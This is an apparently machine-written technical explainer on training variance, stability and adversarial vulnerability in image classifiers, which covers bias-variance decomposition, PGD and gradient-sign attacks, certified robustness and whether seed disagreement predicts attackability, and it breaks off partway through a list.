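# Model variance, sensitivity to training and vulnerability to adversarial inputs

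## What do model variance, training sensitivity and adversarial vulnerability mean?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers by fitting the function to examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer the model should give. A prediction can then change for two different reasons. Someone may retrain the model on slightly different data or with another random seed (the number from which a computer generates its random choices), or may alter the input slightly without changing the model. Statisticians have long studied the effect of retraining, which they call variance. The study of deliberately altered inputs, usually called adversarial examples, is newer.

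### Two experiments on an image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network on it 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. On average, the networks classified 94.42% of the test images correctly. But only 21,736 of the networks, or 36.2%, classified test image 776 correctly, so whether a single network gets that image right depends on the seed.

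Adversarial vulnerability can be tested on a single trained network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a pattern to a photograph that shifted each value in the image by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The change was invisible to the eye, but it altered the classification given by GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. Such a pattern is called an adversarial perturbation, a small input change, within a stated limit, chosen to make the model err. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported the phenomenon in neural networks, and the definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation.

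Variance is a property of a training procedure, which is everything that turns a dataset and a random seed into a trained model, including the architecture, optimization method, settings and number of passes over the data. It is the spread of predictions for a given input across models produced by repeating the procedure with new data, new seeds or both. A variance figure means little unless the reader knows which of these changed. Jordan's definition counts the dataset as part of the procedure, so only the seed varies. A single trained model has no variance in this sense, because its answer to a given input, such as image 776, is the same each time it runs.

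Adversarial vulnerability is a property of a single trained model. With its weights fixed, a model is vulnerable on a given image if some perturbation within the limit makes it err. Two broader terms also differ in whether they describe one model or several. Training sensitivity is how much a model's predictions change when it is retrained with different data, a different seed or a different data order. Input sensitivity is how much one fixed model's output changes when its input changes slightly.

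Retraining a model many times and attacking every copy shows how much vulnerability itself varies. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies certified robustness, meaning a proof that no perturbation within a set limit changes the model's answer. Across only 10 seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8% and the gap between the best and worst models was 83%. Earlier work on the ordinary accuracy of an ImageNet network found a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5% across 50 seeds. A robustness figure from one model is therefore weak evidence about the training procedure, and a good average for the procedure doesn't guarantee that the deployed model is robust.

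### Where differences between runs come from

Some of the randomness comes from the data. The training set is one of many possible samples, and a different sample would have produced a different model. The labels may also contain random errors, known as label noise. The rest of the randomness comes from training. The weights start at random values, and the computer shuffles the examples. Many procedures also alter the training images at random (flipping some left to right, for instance) or switch off random parts of the network at each step.

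Even with all of these held constant, the hardware adds a little more variation. Graphics processors often do arithmetic in an order that varies from run to run, because this is faster, and the rounding errors then differ. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) measured a difference of only 0.003% in the output of a single such operation, but *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that this variation in arithmetic alone made the weights of separate runs diverge within 100 training steps.

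Summers and Dinneen then compared the sources, training 100 CIFAR-10 networks for each source or combination of sources. The standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.21 and 0.26 percentage points whether they varied the initial weights, the data order, the hardware arithmetic or everything at once. To find out why the effects were so similar, they changed one weight in the first layer by a single bit, the smallest change a 32-bit number allows. After three passes over the data, the original network and the altered copy had accuracies of 30.85% and 41.27%, although both finished near 90%. Over many such runs, the one-bit change produced roughly as much variability as any other source. Training amplifies the initial difference between networks, so the size of that difference hardly matters.

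### The bias–variance decomposition

For squared error there is an exact way to separate what a procedure gets wrong on average from what varies between its models. Write ŷ(x) for a model's output at input x and y for the true answer. Then, averaging over repeated training and over any randomness in the answer itself,

E[(ŷ(x) − y)²] = (E[ŷ(x)] − E[y])² + Var[ŷ(x)] + Var[y]

or in words: expected error = bias + variance + noise. Bias is the squared gap between the average prediction of the retrained models and the true answer. (It has nothing to do with bias in the sense of social unfairness.) Noise is the part that no model could remove, because the answer is itself partly random.

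Suppose three retrained models output 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 for an input whose true answer is 1, with no noise. Their average is 0.9, so the bias is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The outputs differ from that average by 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so the variance is (0 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.0067. Bias and variance add up to about 0.0167, which equals the mean squared error, (0.01 + 0.04 + 0)/3.

An ensemble combines the outputs of separately trained models by averaging or voting. Averaging these three outputs gives 0.9, with a squared error of 0.01. This removes the variance but leaves the bias, and reducing variance is the usual reason for building ensembles. The decomposition also applies when an attacker alters the inputs separately for each model, and its two terms are then called adversarial bias and adversarial variance.

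The arithmetic is less simple for classification. If an output above 0.5 counts as a "yes", all three models answer correctly, so the variance of 0.0067 corresponds to no disagreement. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* that the error rate has no such clean decomposition, though they show that it is at most four times the squared-error risk. Variance in the outputs and disagreement in the final answers are therefore related, but they have to be measured separately.

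There is also more than one variance to measure. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes redrawing the whole training set from keeping the training inputs and redrawing only their labels, and the two choices lead to different values of bias and variance. Neal and colleagues separate data from seeds:

total variance = average over datasets of (variance over seeds) + variance over datasets of (average over seeds)

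To estimate the effect of new data without collecting any, they drew 50 resampled training sets, with replacement, from the one they had.

This split depends on which source one conditions on first, and Adlam and Pennington (2020) show in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* that the choice can mislead. In the simplified network they analyse, the same spike in variance counts as "variance due to optimization" under one order and "variance due to sampling" under the other. They instead divide the total variance into a part explained by the data alone, a part explained by the initial weights alone, and an interaction explained only by the two together. (The data part divides further, into the choice of inputs and label noise.) Varying the weights on fixed data produces the weights' part plus the interaction, and varying the data with fixed weights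 produces the data's part plus the interaction. When the interaction is large, varying either source alone therefore produces almost the full variance.

That would explain what Summers and Dinneen saw, and recent language-model runs provide some evidence of the same thing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources of variation did not interact, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The evidence is weak because each estimate comes from only five runs.

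### Stability: replacing one training example

Variance describes what happens when the whole dataset is new. Learning theorists more often work with a smaller change. Algorithmic stability is a bound on how much the result of training can change when one training example is replaced. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, gave the strictest common version, uniform stability, in which the bound β must hold for every training set and every test example z:

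|loss at z after training on S − loss at z after training on S′| ≤ β

where S and S′ differ in one example. (Their original definition removes an example instead of replacing it, which at most doubles β.) They count an algorithm as stable when β shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number m of training examples grows.

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) extended the definition to training with random choices by averaging the loss over those choices before comparing. They proved that the expected gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data is no larger than the resulting stability bound. For stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, the bound on smooth convex losses with suitably small steps is 2L²/n times the sum of the step sizes, where L limits how steep the loss can be and n is the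 number of training examples. The bound shrinks with more data and grows with longer training. Because the definition uses an average, a training procedure can count as stable even if its individual runs differ widely from seed to seed.

Stability limits the variance that comes from data. Bousquet and Elisseeff use an inequality due to Steele, which applies to any quantity computed from independent examples. The variance of the quantity is at most half the sum of the expected squared changes from replacing each example in turn. For example, suppose the quantity is a model's output at one fixed input, and the model is trained on 10,000 examples. If replacing any one example changes the output by at most 0.001, the variance is at most 10,000 × 0.001² / 2 = 0.005.

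Prediction stability concerns the predicted class rather than the loss. *Stable and Fair Classification* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2019) defines it as a bound on the probability that two models, trained on sets that differ in one example, classify a random input differently, and connects it to uniform stability. Suppose the sign of a model's output decides the class, and replacing one training example can change the output by at most 0.02. An input that scores 0.5 then cannot change class, but one that scores 0.01 can. In each of these definitions, both models receive the same test input.

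### Attacks and defences

Ordinary risk is a model's expected loss on fresh data. Adversarial risk is the expected loss when every input is replaced by the worst one within reach of the attacker. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with weights θ, loss L and perturbation δ, it is

ρ(θ) = E over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

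The average runs over inputs and their answers, with θ fixed throughout, so retraining does not enter the formula.

The perturbation radius, written r or ε, and a measure of distance determine which δ are allowed. The usual measures are the maximum norm (ℓ∞), which limits the largest change to any single value in the image, and the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius is meaningless without its norm, because the same change can have a different size in each. For example, shifting each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 colour image by 8/255 is a change of 0.031 in the maximum norm and 1.74 in the Euclidean norm.

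Finding the true worst case is generally too hard, so researchers approximate it, usually with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from the image or a random point near it and computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses ten steps, each a quarter of the radius long. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable at that input, but a failed one doesn't prove that the model is robust there, since a better attack may exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching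 similar losses. They took this as evidence that a model that withstands PGD would also withstand other attacks that rely on gradients, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist.

Adversarial training uses the attack to train the model. It is a min–max problem, because the weights θ should minimize the same loss that the attacker maximizes. In practice, each training step first runs PGD against the current model and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The perturbations have to be recomputed at every step because each update changes the model. In this literature, "robust" before a measure means that it is computed on attacked data, so robust training error is the error on perturbed training examples.

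Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the model classify each copy and takes the majority vote. If the majority is large enough, one can prove that no perturbation within a certain radius will change the result. Yu and colleagues use the same name for the corresponding training method, which adds fresh random noise to each batch of examples.

A perturbation made for one model can also mislead another, which researchers call transfer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* already reported that a relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples made for one network misled networks trained from scratch with different initial weights, or on a training set with no images in common.

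### Interpolation and the jagged boundary

A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly or almost exactly, noise included. The interpolation threshold is the point at which a training procedure can only just do this. For example, a polynomial with ten coefficients is at the threshold when fitted to ten data points. It can pass through all of them in only one way, and it may have to swing wildly in between. With a hundred coefficients, infinitely many curves pass through the same data points, and some of them vary gently.

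Neal and colleagues found that both bias and variance fell as their networks grew wider. Classical theory held that variance rises as models grow and bias falls, so that a medium-sized model does best. In double descent, test error rises as the model approaches the interpolation threshold, where it can just fit its training data, and falls again beyond it. Adlam and Pennington trace the peak in their simplified network to the interaction between the data sample and the initial weights, and find that label noise makes the peak worse but isn't needed to cause it. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) derives separate formulas for the variance due to label noise, initialization and sampling in a similar setting, but they leave out the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Under adversarial training, the threshold also depends on the attack. Yu and colleagues place the robust interpolation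 threshold at the smallest attack radius for which robust training error exceeds 2%.

The intuitive link between the two sensitivities comes from interpolation. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class, separated by a decision boundary. When a model overfits, it follows the accidents of its training set, including mislabelled examples, so its boundary becomes jagged as it bends around individual points. Retraining on another sample moves the bends, and inputs near them change class. A jagged boundary also runs close to many inputs, so a small change in the right direction is enough to move one across it. On this account, the jagged boundary makes the model both sensitive to its training sample and vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

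The idea is about as old as the research on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed a different explanation, report early speculation that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little model averaging and too little regularization (penalties or limits that keep a model simple). Yu and colleagues set out to test a related argument, that adversarial training makes the boundary more jagged because the model must fit a whole neighbourhood around each training point, and that variance should rise as a result. The original idea can be checked, because it implies that procedures with high variance should produce vulnerable models and that images on which the retrained networks disagree, such as number 776, should be among the easiest to attack.

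## Does dependence on the training data imply dependence on small input changes?

Dependence on the training data does not generally imply dependence on small input changes. One can easily construct procedures that have either one without the other, but for some linear models the two are exactly linked.

### Two counterexamples

A training procedure that ignores its data and seed and always returns the same linear rule has zero variance, but that rule can still be sensitive to small input changes. The rule might multiply each of an input's 10,000 values by 0.01, add the results and output "yes" if the total, called the score, is above zero. An attacker who raises every value by 0.01 then raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. If the values are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the score also has a standard deviation of 1, so an attacker who can push it either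 way can change the output for about 68% of inputs. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.01.

Suppose a procedure tosses a coin and returns either a model that always answers "cat" or one that always answers "dog". If "cat" counts as 1 and "dog" as 0, the variance over seeds is 0.25, the highest possible for outputs between 0 and 1. Both models are often wrong, but their answers don't depend on the input, so no perturbation can change them.

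Nobody would use either procedure, but the two sensitivities can also differ in a rule that predicts well. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) describes a problem for which the constant rule is a very good solution. The task is to predict a quantity y, with standard deviation 1, from m inputs, each of which equals y/√m plus random noise of about the same size. With a weight of 1/√m on every input, the noise averages out and the mean squared error is only 1/m. For 10,000 inputs, the weights are again 0.01 and the error is 0.0001. Adding 0.01 to each input, about as much as the noise already in it, moves the prediction by 1.0 and raises the error to about 1, which is no better than predicting zero every time. The rule is already close to the best possible, so an unlucky training sample can't explain the vulnerability.

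### An exact link for linear models

A linear model outputs w·x, the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the output by w·δ. If the Euclidean length of δ is at most ε, the largest possible change is ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. An attacker achieves this change with a δ of length ε in the direction of w.

Retraining gives a different w each time, scattered around an average w̄. The expected squared length splits into two parts:

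E‖w‖² = ‖w̄‖² + E‖w − w̄‖²

To connect the last term with predictions, suppose that the inputs have an identity second moment, meaning that each has a mean square of 1 and the product of any two different inputs averages zero. The variance of the output over retraining, averaged over inputs, then equals E‖w − w̄‖². Call it V. It follows that

E[worst squared change in output] = ε² (‖w̄‖² + V)

Variance over retraining therefore adds directly to input sensitivity, and the rest of the sensitivity comes from w̄, which all the retrained models share. The constant rule has V = 0 and ‖w̄‖² = 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, so all of its sensitivity comes from w̄. In the coin-toss procedure, only a constant added to the output varies. This adds to the variance but not to input sensitivity, so an attacker can't exploit it.

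Least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training data, shows how large V can be. Suppose the model has 100 independent Gaussian inputs with standard deviation 1, and the answers follow a true linear rule with ‖w‖ = 1 plus noise of variance 1. Each retraining uses n new examples. The fitted weights are right on average, so ‖w̄‖² = 1. For a given matrix X of training inputs, the covariance of the fitted weights is the inverse of XᵀX. Each diagonal entry of that inverse averages 1/(n − 101) over random draws of X, so the 100 entries sum to V = 100/(n − 101).

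| Training examples | V | ‖w̄‖² + V | Typical worst change for ε = 0.1 (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.10 |

With 110 examples, variance accounts for 92% of the expected squared change. With 1,000 it accounts for 10%, and more data hardly reduces the change further, because an accurate model must respond to its inputs as the true rule does. Ribeiro and Schön use a large-sample formula that depends only on the ratio of features to examples. It gives V = 10 at n = 110 and almost the exact value at n = 1,000. The exact V grows without limit as n falls towards 101. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) places the interpolation threshold close to this point, where there are about as many features as examples. With fewer examples than features,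 the formula for V no longer applies.

Ribeiro and Schön show that an attack increases an error of size |e| to |e| + ε‖w‖, so the error under attack includes the error the model already makes. In the least-squares example, the expected squared error before the attack is 1 + V, which also comes to 12.1 and 1.11. Ribeiro and Schön's bounds imply that an attack with ε = 0.1 raises this error by between 1% and 21% at either sample size. The high-variance model has a much larger error under attack mainly because its error was already much larger before the attack.

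### Where the link breaks down

The identity holds for Euclidean attacks but not for maximum-norm attacks, where the worst change is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The square of that sum doesn't split into an average and a variance. In one simulation by Ribeiro and Schön, adding features to an already large model made it more accurate and less vulnerable to Euclidean attacks, but steadily more vulnerable to maximum-norm attacks.

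The assumption about the inputs also fails for images. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the difference between them hardly varies from image to image. A model can put large weights of opposite sign on two such pixels with little effect on its predictions for real images, but an attacker can change the pixels' values in opposite directions. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, work through a case where the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary towards the low-variance direction, from 9 degrees to 81, changes the class of only 0.2% of inputs but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input. If two training runs produced these two boundaries, their predictions would show almost no variance, although one model would be much easier to attack.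 This may be one reason certified robustness can differ so widely between seeds.

Boundary tilting is connected to overfitting. Tanay and Griffin found that when a linear classifier was trained with too little regularization, its boundary tilted to fit the training data, which created strong adversarial examples. More regularization removed the strongest of them.

In classification, the length of the weight vector no longer matters. Doubling all the weights doubles the effect of a perturbation, but it also doubles the score, so every decision stays the same. To flip a decision, an attacker has to move the input across the boundary, which is a distance |w·x|/‖w‖ away. Suppose the sign of the output decides the class in the least-squares example. For these Gaussian inputs, the distance to the boundary has the same distribution whatever the weights are, so an attacker who can move each input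 by up to 0.1 can flip about 8% of them, whether the model was trained on 110 examples or 1,000. Yet two models trained on separate samples disagree on nearly half of all inputs when each sample has 110 examples, and on about 14% when each has 1,000. More data therefore makes the predicted classes depend much less on the training sample without making them any harder to flip.

In a deep network, the gradient of the output with respect to the input plays the role of w for very small perturbations, and it differs from one input to the next. The same algebra splits the expected squared gradient at each input into a shared part and the variance of the gradient, but the variance of the outputs no longer determines the variance of the gradient. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a function of one variable changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Two networks can also differ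 by a large constant and have identical gradients. For larger perturbations, the gradient at the starting point may not predict the change in output well.

### The linear explanation

The best-known early explanation of adversarial examples attributes them to the shared part. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who changes every input by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the score by εmn. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε. They argued that deep networks behave similarly because designers make them largely linear so they are easy to train.

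They turned the idea into an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

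Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested that neural networks resemble a linear classifier that learns about the same weights from different subsets of the data. This stability would explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between models, and it would mean that low sensitivity to the training data helps the attacker. To test the idea, they gave adversarial examples made for a deep network to a linear classifier and a radial basis function network, a nonlinear model whose response weakens with distance from a learned centre. When the linear classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the radial basis function network and the deep network. The difference supports a shared linear component, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that this component doesn't explain all the errors that transfer.

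Tanay and Griffin object that this argument ignores the score itself, which can grow as fast as the change in the score when an image has more pixels. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and both needed a change of about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square) to misclassify 99% of the digits. They also showed that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples, by constructing two classes of images with random noise on the left and either solid black or solid white on the right. A linear classifier separates these perfectly, and the only way to change its answer is to visibly change the right half.

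### Gradients and the number of inputs

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) corrected the growth rate. Networks usually start training with random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so that signals keep the same scale from layer to layer. The worst change in the score is then ε × d × 1/√d, or ε√d. The researchers proved that the gradients of many kinds of deep network grow in the same way before training, almost regardless of architecture. They call the resulting weakness first-order vulnerability because it depends only on the gradient.

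To test whether the pattern survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the gradients grew roughly as √d and vulnerability rose with them. Adversarial training weakened this effect and, at high strength, almost removed it, but accuracy then began to fall.

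The random weights in this theory average zero over seeds, so the average gradient before training is also zero. All of the initial input sensitivity is therefore variance over seeds, the opposite of what Goodfellow and colleagues propose. If trained networks kept only these random gradients, a perturbation made for one network would rarely work on another trained from a different seed. Many perturbations do transfer, so training must add a substantial gradient component that is shared across seeds.

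Later experiments confirm that larger images are easier to attack, but they don't support a single rate at which vulnerability grows with image size. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reduced high-resolution images to between 64 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks on them, with and without defences. They measured the mean squared change per pixel needed for 90% of attacks to succeed. Under the √d law, this change should be inversely proportional to the number of pixels, which differs by a factor of 39 between the smallest and largest images. For the most robust network at each size, the change needed fell by a factor of about 6 on photographs of food and over 20 when the task was to identify which AI generator had made an image. For an undefended ResNet-50, a common image network, the factors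 were about 8 and 130. Some of this spread may be due to chance, because they trained only one network for each combination of settings.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) reports the same trend for two ImageNet classes at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The images' estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, stayed almost constant across these sizes. Adding a border of grey pixels to small pictures of clothing also increased vulnerability. Pixels that are the same in every image can't help a model tell the classes apart, but an attacker can still change them, much as in boundary tilting.

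A rival explanation is that high-dimensional space itself causes vulnerability. It rests on proofs that if each class is spread evenly enough over the space of possible images, almost every image lies close to the boundary of any classifier, however it was trained. Vulnerability would then not depend on training sensitivity. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes are far too concentrated for these proofs to apply. When they put their estimates into one of the proofs, the guaranteed share of vulnerable images was below zero. They leave open whether the effect of image size comes mainly from the data or from the networks.

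### Training past the lowest test loss

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tracked vulnerability during training, on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels a side. With little or no adversarial training, the loss on test images fell for about 40 to 50 passes over the data and then rose. The test error kept falling, which is possible because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Vulnerability rose along with the loss, so stopping at the lowest test loss gave a slightly less accurate but considerably more robust network.

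Over the same period, the gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images. The network's sensitivity to small changes in an image therefore depends partly on whether that image was in the training set. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not measure whether predictions also varied more when the network was retrained. The stability bound of Hardt and colleagues does grow with longer training, which would fit a rise in sensitivity to both the training data and the input, but a larger upper bound doesn't show that the predictions varied more.

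## Are the inputs on which retrained models disagree also the easiest to attack?

The inputs on which retrained models disagree are, to some extent, also the easiest to attack, because both retraining and an attack can easily change the predicted label of an input close to the decision boundary. But retrained models also agree on many inputs that are easy to attack, so their agreement is weak evidence that an input is hard to attack.

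### How much retrained models differ

Average accuracy hardly depends on the seed. The test accuracy of Jordan's 60,000 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst networks differed by 1.4 points. Even these figures overstate the real differences, because a network can score well by chance on a particular set of 10,000 test images. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half. On the second half, they were only 0.02 points better than average. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy, meaning accuracy on unlimited similar images, was 0.033 points. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a much faster training procedure, with 10,000 runs per setting.

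Answers to individual images vary far more than average accuracy does. On average, pairs of networks that Summers and Dinneen trained disagreed on about 10.6% of the test images. Average accuracy stays almost constant because the differences cancel out. When one network misclassifies an image that another gets right, the reverse usually happens on a different image. Jordan found that errors on different images are nearly independent. For example, 60.7% of the networks in that study classified image 796 correctly, and 36.2% classified image 776 correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

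In some cases, true accuracy varies more between runs. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each, the larger model's true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 percentage points, ten times that of the smaller model. True accuracy also varies more when the test data differ from the training data. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, its standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object.

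In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds and tested them on ordinary images, digitally corrupted images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

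| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over 50 seeds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones, so a developer couldn't have used the ordinary test to identify the networks that handle pixelation well. On ObjectNet, average accuracy was nearly the same for every seed, but two networks disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease, whose performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

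Newer procedures designed to resist corruption can have the same weakness. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports eight runs of one such procedure, with accuracy ranging from 68.2% to 68.5% on ordinary ImageNet images but from 34.2% to 37.6% on corrupted ones. One unusually good run accounts for about half of the spread on corrupted images.

### Differences under attack

Adversarially trained networks give fairly consistent results under attack from run to run. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs on a hundred-class image dataset in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. Accuracy under PGD averaged 22.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, compared with 0.27 points on unaltered images. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies attacks that change only a few pixels. It reports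 standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.7 points for four training methods, but these are rough because they come from only three runs per method.

The results for certified robustness are very different. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, the ten MNIST classifiers whose certified robustness had a spread of nearly 29 points differed little in accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. The large spread is partly due to the choice of radius. On average, 82% of images were certified as robust at a radius of 0.006, 54% at 0.007 and 22% at 0.008, so each increase of 0.001 left about 30% of the images without certification. A small difference in certifiable distance, about 14% below average, could therefore lower a network's share of certified images by nearly 30 points.

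Chance alone does not explain the differences between these networks. When the researchers split the 100 test images into two halves, the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 96.6%. If each image had passed or failed independently, the standard deviation across networks would have been at most 5 points. The evidence is weaker for their second task, recognizing frost in images of Mars. At five of the six radii they tested, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, not much more than chance could produce.

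Whether an image gets a certificate also depends on the program that searches for the proof, which had five minutes per image. When it failed, the image may have been vulnerable or just too hard to verify, so some of the spread may come from differences in how easy the networks were to verify. The MNIST networks also had no adversarial training, so nothing in training pushed different seeds towards the same level of robustness.

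### Why the two weaknesses should coincide

A simple example shows why retraining and attacks might affect the same inputs. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when its score is above zero, and consider an input whose correct answer is "yes". Let m be the input's margin, which is its average score over many retrained models. Let s be the standard deviation of the score across those models, and g the length of the score's gradient with respect to the input.

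If the scores follow a normal distribution, a retrained model gets the input wrong with probability Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An attacker with a perturbation radius of ε can lower the score by about εg, which is enough to flip the answer of a typical model if

m < εg

A small margin therefore makes an input vulnerable to both retraining and attack. If s and g were the same for every input, the inputs that change class most often after retraining would be exactly the ones that need the smallest perturbation.

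Now suppose that s = 0.25, ε = 0.1 and g = 8, so the attack lowers the score by 0.8. A retrained model then fails if its score before the attack was below 0.8.

| Margin m | Retrained models that are wrong without an attack | Retrained models that are wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 88% |
| 1.0 | 0.003% | 21% |

The first input changes class in about a third of retrainings, and the second in only one in 44. Yet an attacker can change the class of either one in a typical model. Someone who trained ten copies and found they all agreed on the second input would learn almost nothing about whether an attack on it would work.

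Almost every retrained network classifies the third input correctly, but about one in five can be attacked on it, so networks can agree on nearly every answer and still differ in robustness. In reality g also varies between seeds, and a network with steeper gradients than the others will be easier to attack on many images. That would fit the high correlation between the two halves of the MNIST images.

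Retrained networks can also agree on nearly all of a dataset even when most of it is vulnerable to attack. Each of the ten MNIST networks was at least 99.4% accurate, so any two of them could disagree on at most 1.2% of the test digits. But the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, at a much larger radius, made a different network misclassify nearly 90% of the test digits. With a gap this large, retrained networks must agree on most of the digits that an attack can make a network misclassify.

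Inputs on which retrained models disagree aren't always easy to attack either. If the gradient of the first input were 0.5 instead of 8, the attack would lower its score by only 0.05, too little to flip a typical model, but the input would still change class in 34% of retrainings. In general, an attacker must move an input by about m/g, while its stability under retraining depends on m/s. Both ratios depend on m, but g and s can vary separately across inputs.

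There is some reason to expect g and s to rise together. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) studies counterfactuals, which are inputs altered to get a different decision, such as a rejected loan application changed to show a higher income. A retrained model may reject the altered application that the original model would have approved. The paper proves that the original model's confidence in a prediction, together with a limit on how steeply its output can change nearby, indicates how hard it is for a changed model to overturn that prediction. On this analysis, both retraining and attacks can more easily overturn predictions in regions where the output changes steeply.

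### What researchers have measured

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*. They wanted to find out which images are typical of a dataset and which are outliers, and ranked the images in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in five ways. Three of the rankings matter here:

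- **Attack distance:** the Euclidean length of the smallest perturbation they could find that changed the image's class.
- **Change after further training:** how much the model's output for the image changed when they trained the finished model further on data it had not seen.
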